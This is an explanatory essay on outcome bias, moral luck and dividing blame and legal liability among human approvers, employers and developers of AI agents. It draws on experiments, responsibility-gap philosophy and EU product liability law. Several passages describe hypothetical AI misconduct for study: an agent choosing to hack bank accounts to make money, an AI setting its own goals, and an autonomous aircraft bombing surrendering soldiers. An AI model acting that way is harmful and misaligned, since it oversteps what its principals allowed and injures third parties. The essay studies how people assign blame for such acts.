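Kneer and Skoczeń call the effect on blame a bias because of how people judge the two endings when they read them side by side. Of the 84 people who did this, about four in five gave the two farms the same probability of flooding, or figures within five percentage points of each other. Their judgements of negligence also mostly matched. If the result were part of what people mean by risk, they would still have said that the flood had been more likely on the farm that flooded. People who see only one ending seem to infer the risk from the result, and to reject that inference when they see both.

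By the same test, punishing harm more severely is not a mistake about the meaning of punishment, because about half the participants still did so when they saw both cases. Part of the effect may still be a mistake, since comparing the cases roughly halved it.

Nobes and colleagues offer a more generous explanation, which they call "reasoned re-evaluation with the benefit of hindsight". Someone who reads that Garmess found a burglar may never consider that it could have been anyone else. A reader who learns that he killed a friend sees that risk, realises that he should have called out first, and changes her mind accordingly. This would also explain why comparing the endings reduces the effect, because everybody has then thought of both possibilities.

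Most of these experiments fit either explanation. A better test uses a risk that people know in full before they learn the result. In the heart operation experiment, participants had to state the 8% death rate correctly before they could rate the decision, so the failure can't have alerted them to a danger they had overlooked. It still lowered their ratings by more than a point. Because they had incomplete information about the patient, participants could reasonably have inferred from the failure that the physician missed a warning sign. They couldn't make a similar inference from the result of a lottery with known odds.

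The two explanations also differ in which engineer people misjudge. People are too hard on Ruth if the effect is hindsight bias, but too easy on Omar if it is reasonable learning, because whatever they learned about backups from the loss was just as true of his. Either way, the correction is to judge both engineers by the same estimate of the risk.

Even reasonable learning from the loss can lead to unfair blame for Ines. Suppose her manager decides afterward that she should have kept a second copy of the records on separate storage. Ines isn't negligent just because her manager has now thought of this. Kneer and Machery point out that law and most ethical theories define negligence by the risk when the person acted. After the backup check, the remaining expected loss was $1,000. If the second copy would have cost $1,500, it was never worth making. If it would have cost $50 and removed most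 of the remaining risk, and a reasonable engineer would have thought of it, the criticism is fair, but it applies equally to Paul.

### When an algorithm makes the choice

Two experiments examined how people treat someone who hands a decision to a machine. One of them used a lottery with known odds. Ismagilova (2023), in *Human technology interaction*, a doctoral thesis, describes this experiment, which she ran with Matteo Ploner and 901 participants. One participant, the principal, entrusts money to another, the agent, who decides how much of it to put into a risky investment. The investment makes a profit of 250% with probability 1/3 and loses everything with probability 2/3. Its average return is

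2.5 × 1/3 − 1 × 2/3 ≈ 0.17

or a gain of about 17%, although it usually fails. The agent can choose the amount herself or delegate the choice to an algorithm, and receives the same fixed fee whatever happens. The principal can then reward her with up to 50 points or fine her up to 50.

Of the 400 principals who gave rewards or fines, half did so before seeing the result and half afterwards. Those who knew the result gave larger rewards after a success than after a failure. The gap was about the same whether the agent had chosen the investment or delegated the choice.

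Reasonable learning can't explain this gap, because the principals knew how much money had gone into the investment and the odds were fixed. The result gave them no new information about the quality of the choice. But a principal who has just made a large profit may simply want to share it. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how people hand out rewards than about how they judge decisions.

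*Ain't blaming you* (Ismagilova and Ploner, 2025), the published version, also reports a significant outcome effect with and without delegation. Agents did not delegate more often or take less risk when they expected principals to see the result first, so there was no sign that they were using the algorithm to avoid blame.

Delegating to a machine may still offer some protection from punishment. Ismagilova cites an experiment by Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), who found that handing a decision to an algorithm helped people avoid punishment even more than handing it to another person did.

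The studies' results may differ because they made different comparisons. Feier and colleagues compared handing a task to a machine with handing it to a person. Ismagilova compared handing a task to an algorithm with keeping it. Her algorithm also had no skill of its own, since it picked at random from investments other people had made in an earlier session. The loss then came from a lottery, so nobody could say the algorithm had malfunctioned.

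As an approver, Ruth neither handled the database change alone nor delegated it completely, because the agent proposed it and she accepted. The protection that Feier and colleagues found might well disappear if she had chosen an unreliable agent when a reliable one was available. It would be risky for her to count on that protection.

Comparing people side by side may not stop managers from rewarding good luck. About half of Kneer and Skoczeń's participants gave different punishments to two equally careless people, even when comparing them directly. A company that reviews Omar and Ruth side by side may therefore blame them equally but still give Omar the bigger bonus, unless it ignores results when setting bonuses.

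People may also give less credit for a good decision when a machine made it. *Delegation to Humans and Algorithms in Financial Decision Making* (2026) describes a trust game in which one player decides whether to lend money and another decides whether to repay it. Borrowers repaid less often when the lender had delegated the decision, and even less often when the delegate was an algorithm. Their explanation was that the lender had put in little effort. This finding may not apply to approvals, because a loan is partly a favour, and people may value effort more in a favour than in a task. But if people give credit for effort, Paul should get more for testing the backup himself than for clicking "approve".

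An approver can also try to stop an action after approving it. In the Indiana case *State v. Smith* (1980), Smith stabbed his uncle and chased him up the street. He felt remorse only after his uncle collapsed, and then rushed him to hospital. The uncle survived, so Smith could seek a lighter punishment for having prevented the death. In most US states he would have had no such defence if his uncle had died, however hard he had tried to save him. *Renouncing the attempt versus perpetration distinction* (Skoczeń, 2023) found in experiments with 479 participants that ordinary people see no meaningful difference between a successful and an unsuccessful attempt to undo a crime. By the same reasoning, if Ruth noticed the danger and pressed "stop" a second too late, she should get as much credit for trying as if she had saved the data.

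### Corrections that worked in tests

Kneer and Skoczeń tested three ways to reduce the outcome effect, in addition to having people compare both cases. The table gives the size of the effect (*d*) in the flood story before and after each correction.

| Correction | Effect on blame | Effect on punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the risk before learning the result | 0.70 → 0.56 | 1.18 → 0.83 |
| Compare both cases | 0.70 → 0.49 | 1.18 → 0.63 |
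| Read both possible endings, then learn which one happened | 0.94 → 0.48 | 1.22 → 0.44 |
| Read an expert's figure for the risk | 0.70 → 0.38 | 1.18 → 0.63 |

Estimating the risk first helped least. Participants read about the farm, estimated how likely a flood was and only then learned what had happened. When they estimated the risk again, those who had read about the flood still gave higher figures than those who hadn't. In the flood and driving stories combined, this correction did not significantly reduce the effect on negligence or blame. People don't seem to feel bound by their earlier estimate. A manager who has written down a figure in advance would therefore do better to use it in the review than to make a new estimate and expect the old one to prevent bias.

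Reading both endings worked much better. When participants read that the river might stay low or might flood, and then learned which had happened, the result no longer significantly changed their estimates of the risk or their judgements of negligence. Any manager can do something similar before judging Ruth, by writing a short account of the same approval in which the change works and nobody notices the skipped check, then deciding what Ruth would deserve in that version. For Ines, the manager can use Paul's afternoon, when nothing went wrong, as the other version.

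In the last test, participants read that Ms Russel's case had gone to court, where an expert witness put the chance of a flood that year at 5%. The result then made no significant difference to their estimates of the risk or to their judgements of negligence. More than half of them still put the risk above 5%, as if they only partly believed the expert.

Kneer and Skoczeń conclude that the expert's figure worked best, but their numbers make it hard to choose between that and reading both endings. Reading both endings reduced the effect on blame about as much and left a smaller effect on punishment in both stories. The two methods could be combined, though none of these experiments tested that.

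An expert's figure can be wrong. The witness in the story gave one number and nobody challenged it, but a real expert who joins a review after a loss usually knows about the loss and may be as prone to hindsight as everyone else. Kneer and Skoczeń also warn that because such figures have so much influence, they should reflect the scientific consensus instead of one person's opinion. A company could use an estimate made before the approval. If there isn't one, it could give the original request to an engineer who hasn't heard what happened and ask how risky it looks.

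Other methods have had mixed results. Pohl and Hell (1996) found that explaining hindsight bias to people did not reduce it, so a training slide about it probably won't help much. Gino, Moore and Bazerman found less outcome bias among people who took a deliberate approach than among those who followed their gut feelings. Other researchers have found that people rely more on results when they have a lot on their minds, which is a reason not to judge an approver on the night of the incident. Nobes and colleagues suggest deciding how negligent and blameworthy someone was before considering punishment, because results affect punishment most. That is sensible, but their experiments did not test it.

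Most participants in these tests were paid volunteers who read short stories online. They had no customers to answer to and had lost nothing themselves. The effect of knowing the result may be harder to correct in a manager who has lost their own database.

A manager can also check whether hindsight could have distorted the risk estimate enough to matter. Ines's approval was better than refusing as long as the risk without the check was below 5.6%. The true figure was 2%, so her manager would have to overestimate it almost threefold before her decision looked wrong. An overestimate that large is quite possible after a loss, so Ines's case needs an outside estimate of the risk. Ruth's decision to skip the check made sense only if the risk was below 0.044%. Hindsight could explain why she looks careless only if her manager were overestimating the risk by a factor of about 45.

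## Dividing responsibility among the approver, the employer and the developer

Ines's approval still looks reasonable after her manager has corrected for hindsight, but the customers' records are gone. If she isn't to blame, the customers may ask who is. It could be her employer, which decided how many requests she had to handle, or the developer, which built the agent, or it could be nobody.

### The responsibility gap

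A responsibility gap occurs when an AI system causes harm and no person seems to be properly responsible for it. Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) starts from how we treat ordinary machines. The manufacturer's manual describes how the machine will behave. Anyone who then operates it accepts responsibility for the results, and the manufacturer is responsible if the machine behaves differently. Machines that keep learning while they work don't fit this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. No operator told the lift to do this. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted it either, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Such a machine learns by trial and error, so some errors are a normal part of how it works.

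Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are surrendering. The programmers may have warned the army that it could choose wrong targets, and they can't control what it does after learning from experience. The officer who sent it out didn't choose the target. Punishing the aircraft makes no sense if it can't suffer. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commanders' control but too young to be fully responsible. He thinks a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, so he concludes that using these weapons would be wrong.

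### Replies to the gap

In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Königs (2022) defines a responsibility gap as a case in which a system's autonomy makes it unfair to blame anyone. He describes an engineer who sends out a self-driving vehicle without trying to anticipate the risks. She can't predict what it will do, but if it injures bystanders, she is to blame for not trying. So a gap can arise only when everyone involved has taken proper care. But we don't usually blame careful people for accidents with ordinary machines either. Königs challenges people who believe in the gap to describe conduct that is blameless when an autonomous system does the damage but would be blameworthy if a conventional machine had done it.

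Neither Ruth nor Ines provides such a case. Ruth was careless, so there is someone to blame. Perhaps nobody is to blame for Ines's loss, but she would have been just as blameless if she had made the same check and then run an ordinary script with the same odds. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, also deny that there are gaps. They argue that nobody is to blame for some harms, and that people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame for others. They think the real question is whether the machine's level of risk is acceptable.

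Tigard (2021) argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that the technology has not created a responsibility gap. Tigard therefore rejects both the pessimists, who would scale back or ban such systems because of the supposed gap, and the optimists, who hope to bridge it.

Königs also holds that responsibility gaps wouldn't matter much even if they existed. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies that this makes no sense, because such a gap is by its nature something to worry about. They mostly disagree about what "responsibility gap" means. Königs says that if gaps are problems by definition, then his claim is that there aren't any.

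The critics seem right about most approvals. The case is harder when Ines, her employer and the developer all took care, and the harm came from how their work combined. Königs sets such cases aside because they also occur without AI.

### Whether an approver closes the gap

Closing the responsibility gap by requiring a person to approve each action is harder than it looks. Matthias gives the example of a program that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas without a pathologist. He points out that nobody would need the program if an expert were available to check every diagnosis. He adds that people can't supervise a machine that has better information than they do or works too fast for them.

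Sparrow accepts that requiring human approval before an attack would avoid his dilemma for some time, though he expects armies to abandon the requirement as combat speeds up. But he describes a fighter pilot who relies on a computer display to tell friends from enemies. If the display is wrong, we still have to ask who was responsible for the information, even though the pilot made the final decision.

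Tariq, who has ten seconds to approve each account freeze based on a risk score, is in much the same position. If the score is wrong, his approval gives the company a name to put in the incident report but doesn't settle who is responsible for the error. Making him tick a box labelled "I accept responsibility" wouldn't help, because it would give him no more time or information.

An approver is responsible in the ordinary way if they understood the request and could refuse it. If either condition is missing, as in Tariq's case, the approver mostly serves as someone to blame.

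### The moral crumple zone

Tariq may become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human takes the blame when a system they barely controlled fails, which protects the system and the organisations behind it.

Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. At Three Mile Island, a light on the control panel misled the operators into thinking that a stuck-open valve had closed. On the Air France flight, ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot switched off, leaving the aircraft to pilots who had little practice flying by hand at high altitude. In both cases, much of the public blame fell on the operators. These cases show that a crumple zone is possible but not how common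 it is, because Elish chose them to illustrate the idea.

*In the loop, out of sync* (2026) reports two experiments on how people assign responsibility for an AI's mistake. The 780 participants read about an AI tool that wrongly gives a hospital patient low priority, and the patient dies. They rated the responsibility of the AI, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the board that commissioned it. In the experiment with 260 participants, the nurse's rating depended very heavily on whether she had any role in overseeing the AI's decisions, but little on whether she had to authorise every decision or only stepped in when necessary.

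In the other experiment, with 520 participants, the system either met or failed the tracking and tracing conditions for meaningful human control. When it failed them, people blamed the IT staff and the board more, but they blamed the nurse just as much as when it met them. This supports Elish's claim that the nearest person gets blame that doesn't match their control. It counts against the claim that this person shields everyone else, since people also blamed those higher up more. The effect was small, though. The conditions explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings of the IT staff and 3% for the board. If people judge Tariq in the same way, a badly designed screen will slightly increase the blame on his employer without reducing the blame on him.

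### How people divide blame between a person and an AI

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments based on a story about hacked bank accounts. Participants from the UK and the US rated the person's blame and the AI's blame separately, each from 0 to 100.

| Story | Blame for the person | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
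| A person tells an AI to make money by hacking | 87 | 47 |
| A person tells an AI to make money, and it chooses hacking | 50 | 74 |
| An AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |
| An AI tells a person to make money by hacking | 87 | 57 |
| An AI tells a person to make money, and the person chooses hacking | 94 | 26 |

People mostly blamed whoever chose the hacking, but they blamed a human who chose it more (94) than an AI that did (74). When one party ordered the hacking and the other carried it out, people blamed the human more in either role. Judgments of who caused the harm followed a similar pattern.

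A person who asked only for money got less blame than the AI, contrary to a simple version of the crumple zone idea. But that person never saw the plan to hack anyone. An approver falls between the first two rows, because the AI chooses the means and the person then knowingly agrees to them. None of the five experiments included such an approval. Ruth would probably be closer to the first row, since participants seemed to care most about who had acted knowingly and freely.

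Another experiment added a developer who had either skipped safety tests or ignored a warning from them. This lowered the user's ratings, especially when the user had asked only for money, but hardly changed the AI's. Readers may therefore blame the approver more if an incident report mentions only her than if it also describes what the developer did.

Altehenger and Menges (2024), in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, argue that there is some reason to blame an AI because blame has useful functions besides retribution, including changing future behaviour. They treat whether an AI can deserve blame as a separate question. Even if blaming the agent did some good, it would not change the fact that Ruth skipped the check.

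### Answering for harm without fault

Duff's view, that people must answer even for harm they caused blamelessly, suggests a different reply to the gap. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, develops it into a theory of "strict moral answerability". He holds that a person must answer for a harm if two things are true:

1. The person caused it.
2. The person had a duty to guard against that kind of harm.

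Williams's lorry driver meets both conditions, since he killed the child and every driver has a duty to prevent collisions. The parents can therefore demand an account from him even though he drove perfectly. A short answer clears him of blame if it shows that he took proper care. Under strict legal liability, he would be liable even if he proved this.

Kiener builds on an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner, that a reason we fail to act on still applies afterwards. A parent who had reason to take the children to the beach today, and didn't, now has reason to do the next best thing, such as taking them tomorrow or at least apologising. Similarly, the driver's reasons for protecting pedestrians still apply after the accident, and the next best thing now includes answering the family's questions. If he dismissed the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him, he would be disrespecting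 them.

Kiener offers this as the best account of what the driver owes, not as a conclusive argument. Wolf would treat some of the same conduct as a virtue that nobody may demand. Kiener seems right that the driver owes at least an explanation, because parents may demand to know how their child died.

Shoemaker disagrees, arguing that the driver has no judgment to correct and had no opportunity at the time to respond to the danger. Kiener replies that the driver had an earlier opportunity to take precautions against accidents of this kind. Ines also had an earlier opportunity, and she used it to test the backup.

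Baum and colleagues apply this theory to people who set an AI agent's terms in advance, like the research leader whose agent handled her correspondence. They call the terms an "agenda", and argue that writing it, checking the agent's logs and revising it is how she fulfils the duties of her role. If harm follows, we shouldn't ask whether she foresaw the particular message that caused it. We should ask whether the agenda protected what her role required her to protect, and whether she reviewed it often enough for the risk. Three of their cases show how the answer can vary:

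- The agenda is reasonable, and she reads the logs carefully. A confidential draft still leaks through a kind of exchange that had never come up before. She owes her collaborator an account but isn't to blame.
- She left confidentiality out of the agenda, or never read the logs. This is ordinary negligence, and she is to blame unless she has a good excuse.
- She did her part, but the software couldn't represent her instructions properly, or the agent didn't follow them. The provider must then answer for the failure.

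An affected student can demand an explanation even if nobody can work out why the agent declined a meeting. The leader may have to say that she doesn't know why, describe the precautions she took, and apologise.

Baum and colleagues leave out cases where several people share the oversight or where an organisation is in charge, which excludes a lot of workplaces. But Kiener's two conditions are more general and can also apply to someone who approves a single action.

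### Luck in having foreseen the right cases

When the research leader sets the terms in advance, she depends less on how the agent happens to handle one message and more on whether her agenda happens to cover the situations that arise. Baum and colleagues accept that this moves moral luck without removing it. They also consider the objection that their view would "launder luck into fault", so that "her agenda happened not to cover this" becomes "her agenda was inadequate".

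They reply that she has the same duty to answer however the cases turn out. Luck can affect whether her answer justifies what happened, excuses it or leaves her open to blame. But they think we can handle this by distinguishing a fault in the agenda from an innocent failure to anticipate something.

The reply works for answerability, which doesn't depend on fault. It works less well for blame, because it relies on a distinction that is hard to draw in hindsight.

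A reviewer can mistake bad luck for fault even without hindsight bias. Suppose 20 unusual situations each need a rule, and a careful person with a day to work will think of 15 of them, though not always the same 15. If one of the 20 then arises at random, there is a 25% chance that she missed it. If the reviewer asks whether a careful person would have covered that situation, three out of four would have, so leaving it out looks careless. But the same is true of all 20 situations, so a reviewer using this test would blame every careful person who happened to face a situation she had missed.

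It would be fairer to compare the whole agenda with what a careful person could have written in the time available. By that standard, covering 15 situations is enough whichever five are missing, unless one of those was so serious that it should have come first. A research leader who wrote 15 rules about polite replies and none about unpublished work would still be at fault. To apply this standard, a reviewer could ask a few colleagues who haven't heard about the harm to write an agenda for the same agent, and see how much they leave out.

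With this correction, the reply is convincing, but some luck remains. If two leaders write the same agenda and only one draft leaks, only its author has to explain the leak. That hardly matters if explaining it takes an hour, but it matters a good deal if she faces a six-month investigation that feels like a punishment.

### Why sharing responsibility need not reduce it

Baum and colleagues hold that the person who set the terms and the provider can each be fully answerable for the same harm. Following Zimmerman, they deny that more responsibility for one person leaves less for the others. If it did, a company could cut each engineer's blame for an unchecked approval by 90% by collecting ten careless signatures instead of one. Compensation is different because a $500,000 loss is a fixed sum, so each payment reduces the amount still owed.

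People seem to treat blame somewhat as if it were a fixed total to be shared out. In their last experiment, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. Nobody asked participants to divide a fixed total, but average blame for the user who had asked only for money was 28, compared with 50 when the AI was a single system. This looks like a mistake, because the user had done nothing different. Splitting the AI made no significant difference to blame for the user who had ordered the hacking.

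Someone else's conduct can still reduce a person's blame by giving her an excuse. Suppose Ruth's employer had told her that morning that it had just tested the backup. She would deserve less blame for skipping the check because she had good reason to think it unnecessary, not because her employer had taken on part of the blame. A reviewer can ask whether the other party changed what the approver knew or could do. If not, the approver's blame should stay the same.

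When many people are answerable, it can be hard to get an answer from any of them. Kiener's example of a self-driving car crash involves programmers, testers, compliance officers, interface designers and users, and a victim's family could spend months being passed from one to the next. Baum and colleagues treat this as a question of who should answer first. If a database is lost, the company that held the records should probably answer first, because the customers dealt with that company and it can demand explanations from everyone else.

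### What each party owes for Ines's loss

Ines should explain what the request showed, how she tested the backup and why she accepted the remaining risk. Most of this is in the log.

Her employer has to explain the conditions she worked under. Suppose the backup check takes two hours and the company expects ten such approvals in an eight-hour day. An engineer can then check at most four. That policy is careless whether or not it leads to a loss. It didn't cause Ines's loss, because she made the check anyway, but it would partly excuse an engineer who skipped a check to keep up. Baum and colleagues similarly warn that oversight will fail in practice if the person doing it has no support, even if the software is sound. The employer must also explain why it kept only one backup, and it is at fault if a second would have been cheap.

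The developer should explain why the change went wrong. It is to blame if it knew but didn't tell its customers that the agent sometimes carried on after a failed step. If it clearly disclosed this limitation, much of the responsibility passes to the company that chose to use the agent anyway, as Sparrow says of armies that buy weapons with known limits. The developer should still help find out what happened.

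| Party | Owes an account of | Would be to blame if |
|---|---|---|
| Ines | the request, the backup test and the risk she accepted | she had skipped the test without a good reason |
| Employer | the workload, her power to refuse and the single backup | it left no time for checks that mattered, or rejected a cheap second copy |
| Developer | why the agent's change went wrong | it was careless in building the agent, or hid a known fault |

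If all three took reasonable care, the customers can demand an explanation from each but can't fairly blame any of them. The customers may still have a claim to compensation.

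## Deciding who pays and who is punished

The law determines whether the customers get compensation, and it gives results far more weight than most philosophers give them in judging blame. For simplicity, suppose the customers lost the entire $500,000 and want someone to pay it back.

### Negligence, strict liability and crime

Someone who sues for negligence usually has to prove that the defendant broke a duty of care owed to them and that this caused them damage. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* summarises the state's general rule that people are responsible for injuries to others caused by their lack of ordinary care. Omar lacked ordinary care but injured nobody, so he owes nothing. Ruth's customers can try to recover their $500,000, but they may have to rely on their contract with her company because many courts restrict negligence claims for purely financial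 loss.

Ruth is liable only if her carelessness also caused the loss. If 1,000 engineers skip the check, about 20 lose data, and the check would have prevented about 18 of those losses. A court that knew only these figures could hold all 20 engineers liable, since civil claims usually need a probability of just over 50%, and the probability that the check would have prevented any one of these losses is about 90%. But if the log shows that one engineer's backup was sound when she gave her approval and failed an hour later, she has a defence because the check would not have prevented her loss, even though she was as careless as the others.

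Under strict liability, a company has to pay for the damage it causes, however careful it was. Courts have long applied this rule to activities such as blasting, but it doesn't cover database changes. If it did, Ines's company would owe as much as Ruth's, while Omar's and Paul's would still owe nothing. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework when reasonable care can't eliminate the risk that agents pose to other people. Someone might doubt that it is, because negligence law would leave Ines's customers with nothing.

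Criminal law usually requires more than ordinary carelessness, but results matter there too. In England, the maximum sentence for dangerous driving is two years, but since 2022 the maximum for causing death by dangerous driving has been life imprisonment. The Model Penal Code, an influential template for US state laws, gives results less weight by grading most attempts as seriously as the completed crime. Carelessly approving a database change would rarely be a crime. But an approver who recklessly let an agent alter a hospital's drug doses might face a manslaughter charge if a patient died, and probably wouldn't if a nurse noticed the change in time.

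### Honoré on accepting bad results with the good

In *Responsibility and Luck* (1988), the legal philosopher Tony Honoré defended holding people responsible for the results of their actions. He compared acting to betting. We can't avoid making choices whose results are uncertain, and when they go well we take the credit and usually the benefits. He argued that we should therefore also take the discredit when they go badly, even without fault. Honoré called this "outcome responsibility". He thought we would hardly know who we were without it, because we would have no achievements or failures of our own.

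Outcome responsibility doesn't by itself create a duty to pay. Honoré thought the law needs an additional reason, such as fault or an activity that carries a special risk.

Honoré's argument works best when the same person takes the winnings and the losses. Ines's company gains $3,000 from a successful change, while Ines gets her usual salary. If anyone is betting, it is the company, so the argument gives a better reason to make the company pay than to make Ines pay. It gives even less reason to leave the loss with the customers, who didn't choose the bet and may have gained nothing from it.

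Honoré also held that the system is fair only to people who can win more often than they lose. The law of negligence partly ignores this condition, because it generally holds a clumsy or inexperienced person to the standard of a reasonable one. Tariq, with his ten seconds and his risk score, would also fail the condition, but because his employer has given him bets he has little chance of judging well.

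Even a person who usually wins may not be able to afford one very large loss. Someone who gains $100 from each of 1,000 approvals and then owes $500,000 has lost $400,000 overall.

### Waldron on brief carelessness and massive loss

Jeremy Waldron discusses this problem in *Moments of Carelessness and Massive Loss* (1995). Two drivers, named Fate and Fortune, each glance away from the road at a sale in a shop window. Fortune drives on without incident. Fate hits a motorcyclist named Hurt. Hurt will spend the rest of his life in a wheelchair, and he sues Fate for $5 million. Fate was careless for a few seconds, as almost every driver has been.

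Waldron points out that Fate isn't the only person who could compensate Hurt. The usual defence of making Fate pay is that someone has to bear the loss, and Fate was careless while Hurt was innocent. But Fortune was just as careless as Fate, as were many other drivers that day, and money from any of them would meet Hurt's need. New Zealand has paid for accidental injuries through a public scheme since 1974, and in return has largely abolished the right to sue over them.

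One reply is that Fate has a connection to Hurt that Fortune lacks, because he broke Hurt's back. That seems a good reason for Fate to apologise and help, but it is a weaker reason for him to lose everything he owns, especially if he can't pay $5 million anyway. Similarly, Ruth owes her customers more than Omar owes his, but it doesn't follow that she must personally pay $500,000 for skipping a check that would have taken an hour or two.

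Waldron's argument about how to share the cost of compensation doesn't show that the careless should pay nothing. A scheme that paid every victim from general taxes would leave Ruth and Omar with little financial reason to test the next backup.

### Lewis on punishment as a lottery

In *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance* (1989), the philosopher David Lewis asks why we punish a murderer more than someone who tried equally hard to kill and missed. He finds the usual explanations inadequate and suggests another. He imagines a country that openly sentences everyone who attempts murder to draw a straw. Those who draw a short straw suffer the full penalty, and the rest go free or get a milder one. Everyone who commits the same offence then gets the same sentence, which is exposure to the same risk.

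Lewis suggests that our practice may be a disguised version of this lottery, in which the victim's fate takes the place of the straw. A person who exposes a victim to a greater risk also runs a greater risk of full punishment. Lewis argues that we can't condemn the practice merely for treating equally guilty people unequally, because in one sense it treats them the same, but he doesn't conclude that the practice is just.

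If 50 engineers skipped the backup check, an employer could copy the open version by dismissing one of them, chosen by lot. Each careless engineer would have a 2% chance of losing her job, the same as if the employer dismissed only the one whose data disappeared. Most people would probably think the draw outrageous. Lewis's argument is useful because anyone who objects to the draw has to explain why a corrupt backup is a better way to choose.

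The best explanation is probably that the loss, unlike a drawn straw, creates victims who need compensation and reveals the carelessness. These are good reasons to investigate Ruth first, but not to punish her more than Omar once the employer knows about them both.

### A thousand careless approvals

Suppose 1,000 engineers like Ruth and Omar each approve one change without the check. About 20 of the changes destroy data, so the customers lose $10 million in total. There are two simple ways to raise the money from the engineers.

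| Rule | 20 engineers whose data is lost | 980 engineers whose change works | Total | Average per engineer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only those who caused a loss pay | $500,000 each | $0 | $10 million | $10,000 |
| Every careless engineer pays | $10,000 each | $10,000 each | $10 million | $10,000 |

Before anyone knows the results, each engineer's expected cost is $10,000 under either rule. An engineer who cared only about her expected cost would have no preference between the rules, and she would have the same reason to spend $200 on the check under either one.

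Real people do have a preference, because a loss hurts more the larger it is compared with what they own. Economists often model this by assuming that well-being rises with the logarithm of wealth. On that assumption, an engineer with $600,000 would find a 2% chance of losing $500,000 as bad as losing about $21,000 for certain. So the lottery is roughly twice as bad for her as the flat charge, although both raise the same amount.

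It also fails to raise $10 million if the engineers can't pay. If each has $50,000, the customers recover $1 million and bear the other $9 million. Engineers with less to lose also have less reason to check. Checking reduces the chance of loss by 1.8 percentage points, so it is worth $200 to an engineer only if she has more than about $11,100 to lose.

The more basic objection concerns fairness, because two rules with the same expected cost can still treat people very differently afterwards. Ruth's earlier 98% chance of owing nothing doesn't help her pay her mortgage. Lewis could reply that she accepted the same odds as Omar, but engineers rarely know those odds, and nobody asked them to agree to the lottery. If the purpose is to punish carelessness, the flat charge seems fairer because it depends on the fault.

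The flat charge is hard to apply because somebody has to find all 1,000 engineers. If inspections catch only one careless approval in ten, the charge has to rise to $100,000 to raise the same sum. Chance then decides who pays by deciding who gets caught. This still has one advantage over letting chance results decide, because a company can catch a larger share of careless approvals by inspecting more logs.

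Extending either rule to careful engineers raises a different issue. Among a thousand engineers like Ines and Paul, about two would have a loss, for a total of $1 million. Strict liability would charge the unlucky two $500,000 each, which is harder to defend as punishment than anything that happens to Ruth.

### Insurance and employer liability

Insurance turns the lottery back into a nearly flat charge. If all 1,000 careless engineers each pay a premium of $10,000 plus a share of the insurer's costs, the 20 with losses pay little more than the others. Ruth pays more than Omar only if her policy has an excess or her premium rises next year.

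But an insured engineer has less reason to be careful. If one engineer in five skips the check and the insurer can't tell which, it has to charge everyone $2,800, the weighted average of $10,000 for the careless and $1,000 for the careful. Ines then pays $1,800 more than her own risk costs, and Ruth saves nothing by checking. The insurer can restore the incentive by reading the logs and charging $1,000 only to engineers who did the check. Otherwise, it can make engineers pay about the first $11,100 of any loss, which is just enough to make the $200 check worth its cost.

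Most approvers never buy such insurance because their employer pays instead. In most legal systems, an employer must pay for harm that its employees carelessly cause in the course of their work. The employee usually remains liable too, but the customers will sue the company because it has more money. The employer may even be entitled to recover the money from the employee. The House of Lords allowed this in 1957 against a lorry driver who had run over his own father, though British insurers later agreed not to use the right in ordinary cases.

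A large employer can spread the risk over many approvals. If its staff make 1,000 careless approvals a year, it can expect between 11 and 29 losses in about 95% of years, costing between $5.5 million and $14.5 million. Its yearly cost is still uncertain, but it varies much less, relative to its average, than the cost of a single approval, which is either $0 or $500,000. A start-up that makes one such approval a year is in almost the same position as Ruth would be on her own, unless it buys insurance.

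Neither arrangement removes luck from punishment. Nobody can insure against prison, and an employer that pays for Ruth's loss may still dismiss her and promote Omar, even though the need for compensation is no longer a reason to treat them differently.

### The European Union's product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) revises the rules on when a manufacturer must pay for harm caused by a defective product without proof of fault. It counts software as a product, so it covers commercial AI agents. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to have their national laws in force. Older products remain under the 1985 directive. Some summaries give the start date as 10 December because the original text read "after 9 December", which the Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum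 to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed to "after 8 December".

Liability under the directive is strict, but a claimant must still prove that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the damage. A court must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence, or if technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, though member states may remove this defence in some cases. An agent that made a mistake isn't necessarily defective. If good agents of its kind fail once in a while and its maker disclosed this, Ines's customers might have no claim.

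Many of them would have no claim anyway, because only natural persons can claim and the directive excludes data used for professional purposes. It would cover a family whose stored photographs disappeared but not a shop that lost its order history. *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction* (Hennis, 2026) discusses an agent that wrongly merges two customers' records in a sales team's database, a loss the directive wouldn't cover either.

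Human approval mostly doesn't change who is liable under these rules. Ruth isn't a manufacturer or part of the supply chain, so she isn't liable under the directive. If a defective agent and her careless approval together destroyed the family's photographs, the agent's manufacturer would still owe the family the full amount, because Article 13 rules out any reduction for a third party's conduct. Her employer would become liable as a manufacturer only if it had substantially modified the agent and then supplied it or put it into service, and clicking "approve" doesn't count as a modification.

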